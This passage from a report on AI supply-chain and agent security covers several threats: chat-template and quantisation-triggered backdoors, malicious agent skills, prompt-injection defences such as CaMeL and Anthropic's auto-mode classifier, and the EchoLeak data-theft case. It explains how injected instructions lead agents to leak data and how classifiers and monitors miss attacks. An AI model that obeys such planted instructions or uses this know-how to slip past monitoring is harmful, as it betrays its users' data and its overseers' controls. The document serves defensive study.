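Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them for users. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample labeled "unsafe" and found that all were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a function that is also useful to attackers.

The three scanners tested classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it uses. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it managed to scan. Fickling flagged nearly all of the harmless files. Yet all three scanners failed to read seven malicious files with unusual packaging, which ordinary machine-learning software would have opened. ModelScan, the third scanner, also read two other malicious files in full and flagged neither.

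DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, traces what the file would do with each function, without running the file. A language model then checks whether that looks like normal loading. In a test with 92 malicious files and 959 harmless ones, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan would raise about 250 false alarms for each correct one, and DITTO would raise about seven, few enough for a person to check.

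DITTO missed none of 92 files, but its true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent, and nobody designed those files to fool it. An attacker who knows that a language model makes the final decision may try to mislead that model. Even a perfect pickle scanner would only show that a file is safe to open.

### Hidden instructions in a prompt template

A prompt template, or chat template, is a short program that adds markers to the model's input to identify who wrote each part of a conversation. GGUF files store it alongside the weights. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security worked on an attack that changes only this template.

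In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered chat templates so that a particular phrase in the user's message would add hidden instructions to the model's input. They tested 18 models. When the phrase appeared, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent on average, and without it there was no measurable change. The model behaves as if it had been backdoored through poisoned training data, but a detector that examines weights would find nothing because the weights are unchanged.

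Hugging Face's scans raised no warning about the altered files because the scans look for malware, and the template was ordinary text. In 2024, a researcher reported that a popular program for running models would execute any code a template contained, and the developers patched it. But even a fully patched program will still add a template's hidden instructions, because templates are meant to add text.

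Templates are much easier to inspect than weights. A company can compare the template it downloaded with the one the original developer published, although many people change templates for good reasons. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 different templates. Reviewing that many short programs is manageable, especially if a language model reads them first. When the paper came out, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes an application for running models at home, had committed to a fix.

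### Models that change when compressed

The usual way to compress a model is quantisation, which rounds its weights. In the simplest version, with a step of size s, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

Rounding a model's weights compresses it. With a step of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. This normally reduces quality slightly, but an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until someone rounds its weights. *ReQOR* (2026) considers three kinds of damage: the compressed model may insert the attacker's material into its answers, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful ones that the original refused. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied this attack to GGUF, the format in which many people download compressed models.

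These attacks require control of the whole model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, showed that an adapter can be enough, even when the model comes from a trustworthy developer. If W stands for the original weights and Δ for the changes the adapter makes, a reviewer who tests the full-size model is testing

W + Δ

but the customer runs

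Q(W) + Δ

The researchers trained adapters to respond to the difference between a model's original weights, W, and its compressed weights, Q(W). One adapter, meant to identify unsafe content, did so correctly on the full-size model but labelled a category of the attacker's choice as safe after the model was compressed. The attacker didn't need to know which compression settings the customer would use.

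As a defence, Li and colleagues recommend testing the adapter on the compressed model as well, and testing it again whenever the settings change. This takes little effort, but the tests need to include examples from the category the attacker chose, which the customer has to guess.

### Malicious extensions for agents

Many agent extensions are skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads when it needs them. Anyone can publish a skill on a marketplace such as ClawHub.

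Ordinary malware usually runs when someone installs it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a task, so it can disguise password theft as part of logging in. But of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories, 86.3 per cent used a simpler method, instructing the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. This method delivers familiar malware in a new way, and it works without a bug in the agent.

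Estimates of how common malicious skills are depend on what researchers count. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills, or about one in 630. One actor accounted for more than half of the activity, and the platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counting republished copies separately. Both counts are minimums, in the second case because the researchers had no time to review every skill their scanner flagged.

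An audit by Liu and colleagues, cited in *SkillProbe* (2026), gives a much higher figure. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of 31,132 skills. That figure includes skills with careless mistakes as well as malicious ones, so it doesn't measure the share that are malicious. A well-intentioned skill can also be risky because it has too much access, and *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that earlier studies hadn't measured this risk separately from bad intent.

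### How signing works

Signing lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how this works for models:

1. The publisher's program calculates a hash of every file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
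3. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, calculates the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

The tools for signing models are free. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced one that works with models of any format and size. If the Hugging Face intruder had replaced a signed model, anyone who checked the signature would have noticed.

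But a signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings, which an attacker can then change without invalidating the signature. Signing every file closes this gap, but only if someone checks the signature. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check at download is still manual.

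A correctly signed model can also be harmful. Suppose the volunteer who compressed the email assistant's model also altered some of the weights, so that the assistant forwards invoices when it receives a certain kind of message, and then signed the finished file with his own key. When the company checks the signature and hashes, they match because the file hasn't changed since he signed it. The original developer's signature can't reveal the tampering, because even honest compression changes the hash.

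The signature makes the volunteer easier to trace if his key is tied to a real identity. But it may point to the wrong person, because someone who takes over a publisher's account may be able to sign in the publisher's name.

### Repeating the compression

The company could catch the volunteer by compressing the original itself and comparing the two files. Software developers already do something similar. Volunteers can rebuild over 96 per cent of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, and get identical files.

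In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether outsiders could do this with the most downloaded GGUF models. None of the 198 repositories contained all the information needed. All of them lacked details of the computer and software used for compression, which GGUF has no field for. These details matter because different machines can round the same calculation slightly differently, which changes the file and its hash.

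When Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the compression for four of the repositories, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common format from the published information. After they worked out two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. They also found one software setting that made every machine they tested produce the same result, with almost no loss of quality. The initial failure was therefore mostly due to poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix with little effort.

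Repeating the compression shows only that the volunteer was honest. If the original model has a backdoor, an honest compression may copy it faithfully.

### Why nobody can repeat the training

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, April 2026) explains why the same method fails for training. Computers that share the work of training add numbers in slightly different orders, and the resulting tiny differences grow over millions of steps. Two untampered runs of the same program on the same data therefore produce different weights. If an attacker took over a developer's training computers and planted a backdoor, the model could still carry a valid signature and a complete record of its training. Comparing its weights with those from a second run would not expose the backdoor, because the weights would differ even without an attack.

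Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that outsiders repeat the steps that always give the same result, such as preparing the data and compressing the finished model. Only the training would need another kind of evidence, such as a record from secure hardware of which program ran on which data. This would leave much less to take on trust, but the hardware methods don't yet work at the scale of the leading models.

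The study also measured how much ordinary code an AI system depends on. The researchers assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects, which relied directly or indirectly on 11,508 packages. Together they contained about 392 million lines of code. For every line in the chosen projects, their dependencies added nearly four more. The true total is higher because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for parts written in C and C++. Nobody could review that much code by hand, so automated vulnerability discovery is useful here.

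They identify four gaps in how people manage these parts. Users can't verify how a model was made, can't lock a working combination of parts, often don't notice when one part changes the system's behaviour, and can't trace what a model came from. For example, an adapter needs the exact model it was trained for, but no standard file records which model that is, so a mismatch may produce odd answers instead of an error message.

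### Lists of ingredients

A bill of materials is a machine-readable file that lists a model's parts and origins, including the base model, datasets and licences. It is meant to help with tracing. For example, a company could use these files to find every model built with a poisoned dataset.

In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train several well-known image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where possible, but Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software traced the dataset to those models.

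Most publishers don't supply the information needed for a complete AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to create bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The required fields, which mainly identify the model, were always complete. Information about limitations and safety risks was often missing, because the tool could only collect what publishers had written. A bill of materials is also only its writer's claim, so a dishonest publisher can leave out a poisoned dataset.

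### What would justify trust

Some checks could be done once for everyone. An independent group could repeat the compression of each popular model and publish the resulting hash, so thousands of users would only have to compare it with the hash of their own copy. Hosts such as Hugging Face could check signatures automatically at download and warn users when a template differs from the developer's. Repeating Liu and Tsai's count each year would show whether publishers were keeping better records.

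Hosts could also let researchers test their defences by uploading a mix of clean and harmlessly altered models, adapters, templates and skills, without telling the scanning team which were which. The researchers would then report how many altered files got through and how many clean ones the host flagged. Fogel and colleagues' uploads were a small version of this test, with no clean files for comparison.

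To trust a model's weights, a buyer would need evidence from someone other than the trainer that the agreed training took place. The buyer would also need tests of the exact combination of model, adapter, template and compression it plans to use, though these can still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

Whether an agent extension can be trusted depends partly on who is using it. An instruction to copy every appointment to an outside address is theft in one company and a useful backup in another. A scanner can flag the instruction, but the company has to decide whether to allow it.

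## Can the surrounding system limit the harm a manipulated model does?

The system around a model can rule out some kinds of harm, but the strictest limits also stop an agent from finishing some of its work. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents a stranger's email from adding any step to an agent's plan. In a 2026 test of multi-agent systems, it also reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points. Anthropic and OpenAI use lighter protections in their coding agents, which catch many attacks but can't guarantee to stop them all. One such protection cut the attack success rate in Anthropic's hardest coding test from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent.

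### Planning for a model that obeys the wrong person

David C of the NCSC advises developers to assume that an attacker may one day control the model. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) bases its specification on that assumption and describes software that would check each action before an agent takes it.

A developer can filter a chatbot's bad answer before anyone sees it, but an agent's actions, such as making a payment or deleting a database, take effect at once. An agent can also make hundreds of tool calls a minute, too many for a person to follow. The harm may also come from a combination of steps that are harmless individually. Reading a confidential file and sending an email are both normal, but an agent that sends an email right after reading the file may be leaking it.

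Errico therefore puts the control at the point where the model's output becomes an action. A misled model can act on the outside world only through its tools, and ordinary code runs those tools. If the email assistant's sending function refuses unknown addresses, nothing an attacker writes in an email can change how that function works. The function could have a bug, but automated vulnerability discovery is good at finding that kind of problem. Containment moves some of the security burden from the model, where a code search has nothing to correct, to ordinary code.

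### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires. Errico complains that agents often get much more, as when a calendar tool has administrator rights over a company's whole workspace, or a program that only reads a database has permission to change it. With that much access, a small mistake or a single successful injection can do a lot of damage.

The email assistant needs to read messages and save drafts. It may not need to delete anything, so the company could block deletion and let it send mail only to people the customer has written to before. These limits work even if nobody notices the attack.

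Restricting a model's permissions doesn't help when its job requires the dangerous permission. *Operationalizing CaMeL (2025)*, an analysis of how companies might use Google DeepMind's CaMeL design, makes this point about sandboxes. If a sandboxed agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still get it to send confidential data in a message that looks normal.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

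A well-known rule for preventing this kind of theft is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can write, and the ability to send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker needs the strangers' content to deliver the instruction, the private data to have something to steal, and an outgoing channel to receive it. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

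The email assistant has all three because its job requires them. The company could remove any one of them, but the assistant would then be less useful.

| What the company removes | What the assistant becomes | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | A program that answers public enquiries from a separate, empty mailbox | Help with their own mail |
| Strangers' text | An assistant that opens mail only from colleagues | Help with customers and suppliers |
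| A way to send data out | An assistant that writes drafts for a person to send | Automatic replies |

The third version is probably the most useful of these, though "a way to send data out" includes opening a web page as well as sending email, because opening a page sends out its address, which can contain data. The second version protects less than it appears to, since colleagues forward strangers' messages.

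The rule is also only about theft. An agent with no private data could still cancel a meeting or pay a false invoice.

A company can apply the rule one session at a time, which restricts the assistant less. The assistant could start with permission to send and lose it as soon as it opens a message from a stranger. Under Errico's specification, the system would also compare each action with what the user asked for and what the agent has already read. It would always forbid some actions, such as deleting a live database. It would normally forbid deleting a few records too, but not if the user had said "clean up my test data". When the context is unclear, it would hold the action until it had more information. This is sensible, but Errico specifies what such a system must do and doesn't build one. Deciding whether a deletion matches a request also takes judgement, and if a developer uses another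 model to make that judgement, that model can also be wrong.

### An email's journey through CaMeL

CaMeL does not rely on that kind of judgement to decide the order of an agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a working version of Willison's proposal, in which one model makes the decisions and another reads the untrusted material.

Suppose a customer tells the email assistant, "Summarise today's emails from suppliers and send the summary to Priya in accounts." One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. With CaMeL, the work would go like this:

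1. A planning model receives the customer's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the suppliers' emails, has them summarised and sends the result to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the emails and stores them. The planning model never sees what they contain.
3. The interpreter gives the emails to a second model, the quarantined model, which writes the summary. The planted instruction may fool this model, but it has no tools and can only return text.
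4. The interpreter records that the summary came from those emails. It keeps a similar record for every piece of data it handles.
5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks it against the company's security policies. One policy might require that Priya be allowed to read the emails the summary came from.

The invoices stay where they are, because no line of the program forwards them.

### What the design guarantees

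Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request and d the trusted descriptions of the tools. The planning model M produces a plan

P = M(u, d)

and the interpreter then runs the plan on r, the data that the tools return, which includes every email:

actions = P(r)

Since r is not an input to M, someone who writes an email can influence what happens as the plan runs but can't add a step to it. This holds for every possible email, however easily the models are manipulated, as long as the interpreter has no bugs.

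David C warned that language models might never have an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps commands and data apart in a database. CaMeL comes close to creating one around the model rather than inside it, with the plan as the command and the emails as the data.

The guarantee still leaves some attacks possible. If the plan says to alert a manager whenever a supplier reports an overdue invoice, a supplier can trigger the alert by lying. The quarantined model can also write a false summary, which Priya may believe. And if the customer asks the assistant to reply to whatever address an email gives, the email's author chooses the address. Security policies are supposed to catch dangerous cases of this last kind, but somebody has to write them. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies, because the choice of policies would have affected the results.

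CaMeL is also designed to trust the user, so it doesn't prevent jailbreaks. It doesn't protect against a planning model with tampered weights either.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes the use of a restricted form of Python for the plans, because some of Python's features make it hard to work out in advance where a program will send its data. It recommends a simpler language designed for security, with limits on loops and only plain conditions.

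### What it costs in finished work

The planning model has to write its program without access to the data the program will process. It can't handle "do whatever my boss asks in her latest email", because the steps depend on an email it isn't allowed to read. Even for simpler requests, it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that information to every tool's description, as the original CaMeL team had done. They consider this a modest, one-time task for a developer.

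They measured how much CaMeL still reduces task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. They ran 112 tasks on each of five models, after removing 29 tasks that were impossible as written. Giving every agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss might be smaller or larger for a single email assistant.

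A 13-point loss is a lot for a company choosing between two products, and it may explain why developers have preferred lighter protections. But the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models, which are better at planning and writing code. If that continues, the loss will shrink as models improve, and the guarantee will stay just as strong.

### When agents give each other instructions

The guarantee applies to one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several work together. They asked a team of three agents, all running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. One agent read the applicant database, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well.

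The first two plans were unaffected, but the coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the agent that sends mail. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program to carry it out. The researchers call this boundary laundering because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another.

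They also proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of two or more agents can fail in this way if even one of its tools returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and data, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything from a tool's output. For example, the coordinator can tell the mail agent to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", and supply the actual content and recipient as data.

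The team tested this on MultiAgentDojo, its own adaptation of the AgentDojo benchmark, with 949 attacks on each model in each set-up.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

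Every attack that got past the individual protection used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

The column of zeros is weaker evidence for multi-CaMeL than it looks, because GPT-5.5 scored zero even without protection and, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model. The argument about how multi-CaMeL works is a better reason to trust it, since that argument doesn't depend on the choice of attacks.

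### Asking the user first

Most people who use agents have a simpler safeguard, a prompt that asks them to approve each risky action. These prompts would work well if users read them, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, so they can be critical when the question seems worth their time. But a developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless.

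Many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the checks altogether.

To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

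The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding an approval prompt to that check would have made almost no difference. Developers protecting their own files may do better, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two parts of the automated check. The first is a probe that inspects web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injected instruction, the probe adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and stick to what the user asked for.

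The second is a classifier that judges the agent's actions. Reading files and editing the user's own project don't need its approval, because those actions are harmless or easy to undo. Almost everything else goes through a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. If the check flags an action, the classifier reviews it again, reasoning about it before deciding.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the web pages and files the agent reads, so an injected instruction in one of them can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, because a misled agent might produce a persuasive excuse. The classifier can identify a dangerous action, such as sending passwords to an unknown website, without the agent's explanation.

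Like CaMeL, this approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decision. But CaMeL's interpreter follows fixed rules, while Anthropic's classifier makes a judgement that can be wrong. Anthropic also encountered the problem behind boundary laundering. When one agent delegates to another, the second treats the first as its user, so any task it receives looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the work and again when the results come back.

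The two-stage design trades some safety for usefulness. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding the second check cut that to 0.4 per cent, but in a test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it raised the share missed from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent.

The full system also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. These cases did not involve injections, but the same mistake could let an injected action through if it resembled the user's request.

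In response to concerns that blocking makes agents less useful, Anthropic says a wrong block rarely ends the job. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. In a long task with 500 checks, an agent would face about two wrong blocks at an error rate of 0.4 per cent, and more than 40 at 8.5 per cent.

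### How much these checks help

The best figures on what the probes add are in the Fable 5.1 system card, from the coding test with the stronger version of Shade, again with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned on.

| Model | Success rate per attempt without probes | With probes | Scenarios still broken at least once with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
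| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would have worked, but they only reduced the number of scenarios that Shade could break from 38 to 36. A patient attacker would still get in almost everywhere, but would need about eight attempts per success instead of two, and each extra attempt is another chance for somebody to notice.

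Anthropic describes its probes and action classifier as two layers that an attacker would have to beat independently. The Sonnet 5 results show why multiplying the success rates of any two defences is unreliable, since the second may add much less protection than its results elsewhere suggest. If the probes had been as effective for Sonnet 5 as for Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5's attack success rate would have fallen to about 4.4 per cent, but it fell only to 15.76 per cent. The attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 may also have fooled the probes, or Sonnet 5 may respond less to the warnings.

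The browser test went better. Auto mode, which combines the probes and the classifier, cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 2.64 per cent to zero. However, zero successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.3 per cent. The attacks were also a fixed set made for an older model, so nobody had designed them to get past auto mode.

Anthropic commissioned another test from Trajectory Labs, with 720 attempts on each model. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence for auto mode because the average success rate without it was only 0.09 per cent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, automatic review. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 per cent with automatic review. OpenAI has since updated the review, which could change the 5.83 per cent figure.

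Attackers who study a safeguard do better against it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the auto mode classifier for two weeks and told Anthropic about some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Overall, the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. It is encouraging that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but the next team to study the classifier would presumably find more attacks that work.

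A measured reduction like this applies only to the attacks and the product version tested. CaMeL's guarantee covers every attack of one particular kind. Where a mistake does little harm, the reduction is enough, and the guarantee isn't worth having an assistant that sometimes can't finish a task. Where money is at stake, a company might reasonably accept that limitation to get the guarantee.

### Agents that look for bugs

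An agent that reviews code for security flaws has to read text written by strangers, some of whom may be hostile. *Cybersecurity AI (2025)* compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an old flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another person's web browser, and describes security agents as the most dangerous example of the problem.

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies AI policy, asked coding agents to assess the security of an open-source library in which they had planted instructions. The agents ran the researchers' code on the user's computer. According to the institute's *Exploit Brief*, the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code with three models, including Sonnet 5, and against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools were in their automatically reviewed modes with ordinary settings.

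All 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts against Sonnet 5 in auto mode failed, but Milanov and Khlaaf succeeded in their work for AI Now. The results are compatible because Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against another model, while Milanov and Khlaaf needed only one attack that worked. AI Now's result doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, but it does show that a system can be vulnerable even if every attack in a test fails.

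More people will soon be exposed to this danger, because Fable 5.1 lets any customer search source code for vulnerabilities, and the obvious code to check is code from someone the customer doesn't trust. Automated vulnerability discovery can't find this weakness by reading its own source code, because the weakness is in the model.

The AI Now Institute concludes that nobody should use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can either run code or reach important systems. It rejects human approval as a remedy because people under time pressure stop checking. The best evidence for this is an Anthropic experiment in which testers approved more than six out of seven dangerous commands.

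Anthropic argues that the checks don't have to be perfect to be better than what people do now. It says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable advice for a careful expert, but it leaves everyone else relying on the human review that auto mode was meant to replace.

A company could run the reviewing agent on an isolated computer with no passwords, no private files and no internet connection except to the model itself, then wipe the machine. A hostile library might still take control of the agent, but there would be little for it to steal or damage. Reviewing code is one of the easier jobs to contain because it needs far fewer permissions than managing someone's email. AI Now, which tested two products with their standard settings, goes too far in claiming that none of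 the usual protections will work.

Isolation doesn't make the agent's report trustworthy, though, and AI Now also warns against basing security decisions on what such an agent produces. Somebody can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, but if the library's author has persuaded the agent to report that the code is safe, there is nothing to reproduce, and the company may install the library because of that report.

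## Which of these attacks have occurred outside the laboratory?

Most of the confirmed harm involving AI systems has come from stolen credentials, ordinary software flaws, and people using a model to attack somebody else. Criminals have begun hiding injected instructions on websites and selling tools that write them, but there is little evidence of losses. Most poisoning of language models' training data is still done by researchers. This favours the ordinary-security view, but less strongly than it seems to, because public records mostly cover the attacks that view is about.

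### What the public lists leave out

A CVE entry describes a flaw in a named product that its maker can fix, such as the OpenBSD bug. The format doesn't suit a few hundred poisoned web pages, which could affect any model trained on them, or the distillation campaigns against Claude, in which customers collected answers the product was supposed to give.

Even a fixable flaw may go unlisted if it is in an online service, because users have nothing to install and the maker can repair it without telling them. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* concerns a flaw in its AI assistant that the company had already dealt with. Microsoft says it published the entry only "to provide further transparency".

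Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at Trend Micro, which sells security products, searched 330,239 CVEs by keyword and had a language model check the matches. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* reports that 6,086 of them affected AI systems between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, up 34.6 per cent from the year before, while CVEs of all kinds rose 17.9 per cent.

About half of the 6,086 entries concern graphics chips, other AI hardware and the software that runs them. Only 664 entries record the type of weakness, and the most common types are old ones, led by cross-site scripting and code injection. A list of fixable product flaws would look like this whatever attackers were doing, so this pattern is not strong support for the ordinary-security view.

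The number of AI-related CVEs also depends on how hard people look for flaws. It nearly tripled in 2021, from 194 to 539, because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning software. Girnus and colleagues infer from the recent growth in flaws in language-model tools that attackers are targeting AI systems as businesses adopt them. But a CVE shows only that someone, often a researcher, found a flaw. The company forecasts 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related entries for 2026, and automated vulnerability discovery could produce that increase without any increase in attacks.

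AI-specific lists give almost the opposite impression. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 attacks based on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. The analysis classed 53.6 per cent as attacks on the model, 35.2 per cent as attacks on data and only 11.2 per cent as attacks on deployment. The percentages don't show how many of the attacks had victims.

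The AI Incident Database covers victims better, since it collects reports of harm and near-harm. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, but they include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition, both of which can happen without an attacker. The database has a field for an attacker's intent, but contributors fill in such fields inconsistently, so nobody can simply count the attacks. The AI Vulnerability Database has only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. One report describes a model that judged a neutral sentence differently depending on which country the sentence mentioned.

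### EchoLeak, a prompt injection with a CVE

In January 2025, Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents, just by sending an email. The vulnerability, called EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

The email's instructions looked like a normal business request addressed to the recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image link that contained private data. A filter that should have removed the link didn't recognise its format. The image then loaded automatically on the employee's screen through a trusted Microsoft service, which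 passed the data to the attacker.

EchoLeak gives a mixed result under the bug-free-code test. The attack relied on two ordinary flaws, a gap in the filter and a trusted service that would fetch an attacker's address, and this particular theft would have failed without them. It also relied on the model following the attacker's instructions, which was not a flaw in anyone's code.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public heard of it, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe later changes that strip such links and images from incoming outside content, and options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These changes block a route for sending data out and reduce how much outside text reaches Copilot, but they don't give the model a reliable way to tell an instruction from the content of an email. Willison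 (2025) called EchoLeak a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, so the CVE records a fix for only one version of that attack.

The entry fits the event awkwardly. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record in a European database, gives no version number and a one-sentence description of the problem as "Ai command injection". An earlier copy, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it under command injection, while the current record uses a category for injection of any kind. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, but the US database's staff disagreed on both points.

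Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it was demonstrated on a real product. Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had used it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none", but only three days after the disclosure.

### One event in three classifications

People who count attacks also have to decide what kind of attack each one was. The three best-known schemes would describe EchoLeak quite differently.

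| Scheme | What it sorts | How EchoLeak fits |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency | Attacks, by the attacker's method and goal | One indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS | The techniques an attacker uses at each stage | A sequence that begins with an indirect prompt injection and ends with leaked data |
| OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications | Weaknesses in the application | Five separate weaknesses |

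The OWASP row follows Reddy and Gujral, who assign the steps of EchoLeak to prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, disclosure of sensitive information and overreliance. Insecure output handling is a programming mistake that a developer can correct. A tally based on NIST's scheme would therefore count EchoLeak as an attack on a model, while one based on OWASP's could attribute part of it to an ordinary programming mistake.

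Reddy and Gujral also match each step to a control in NIST's security catalogue, which covers all kinds of computer systems. The controls include least privilege and restrictions on where information can flow. Van Tuyl could fairly take this as support, since established controls would have limited the damage even though the deception was new.

### Grading the evidence

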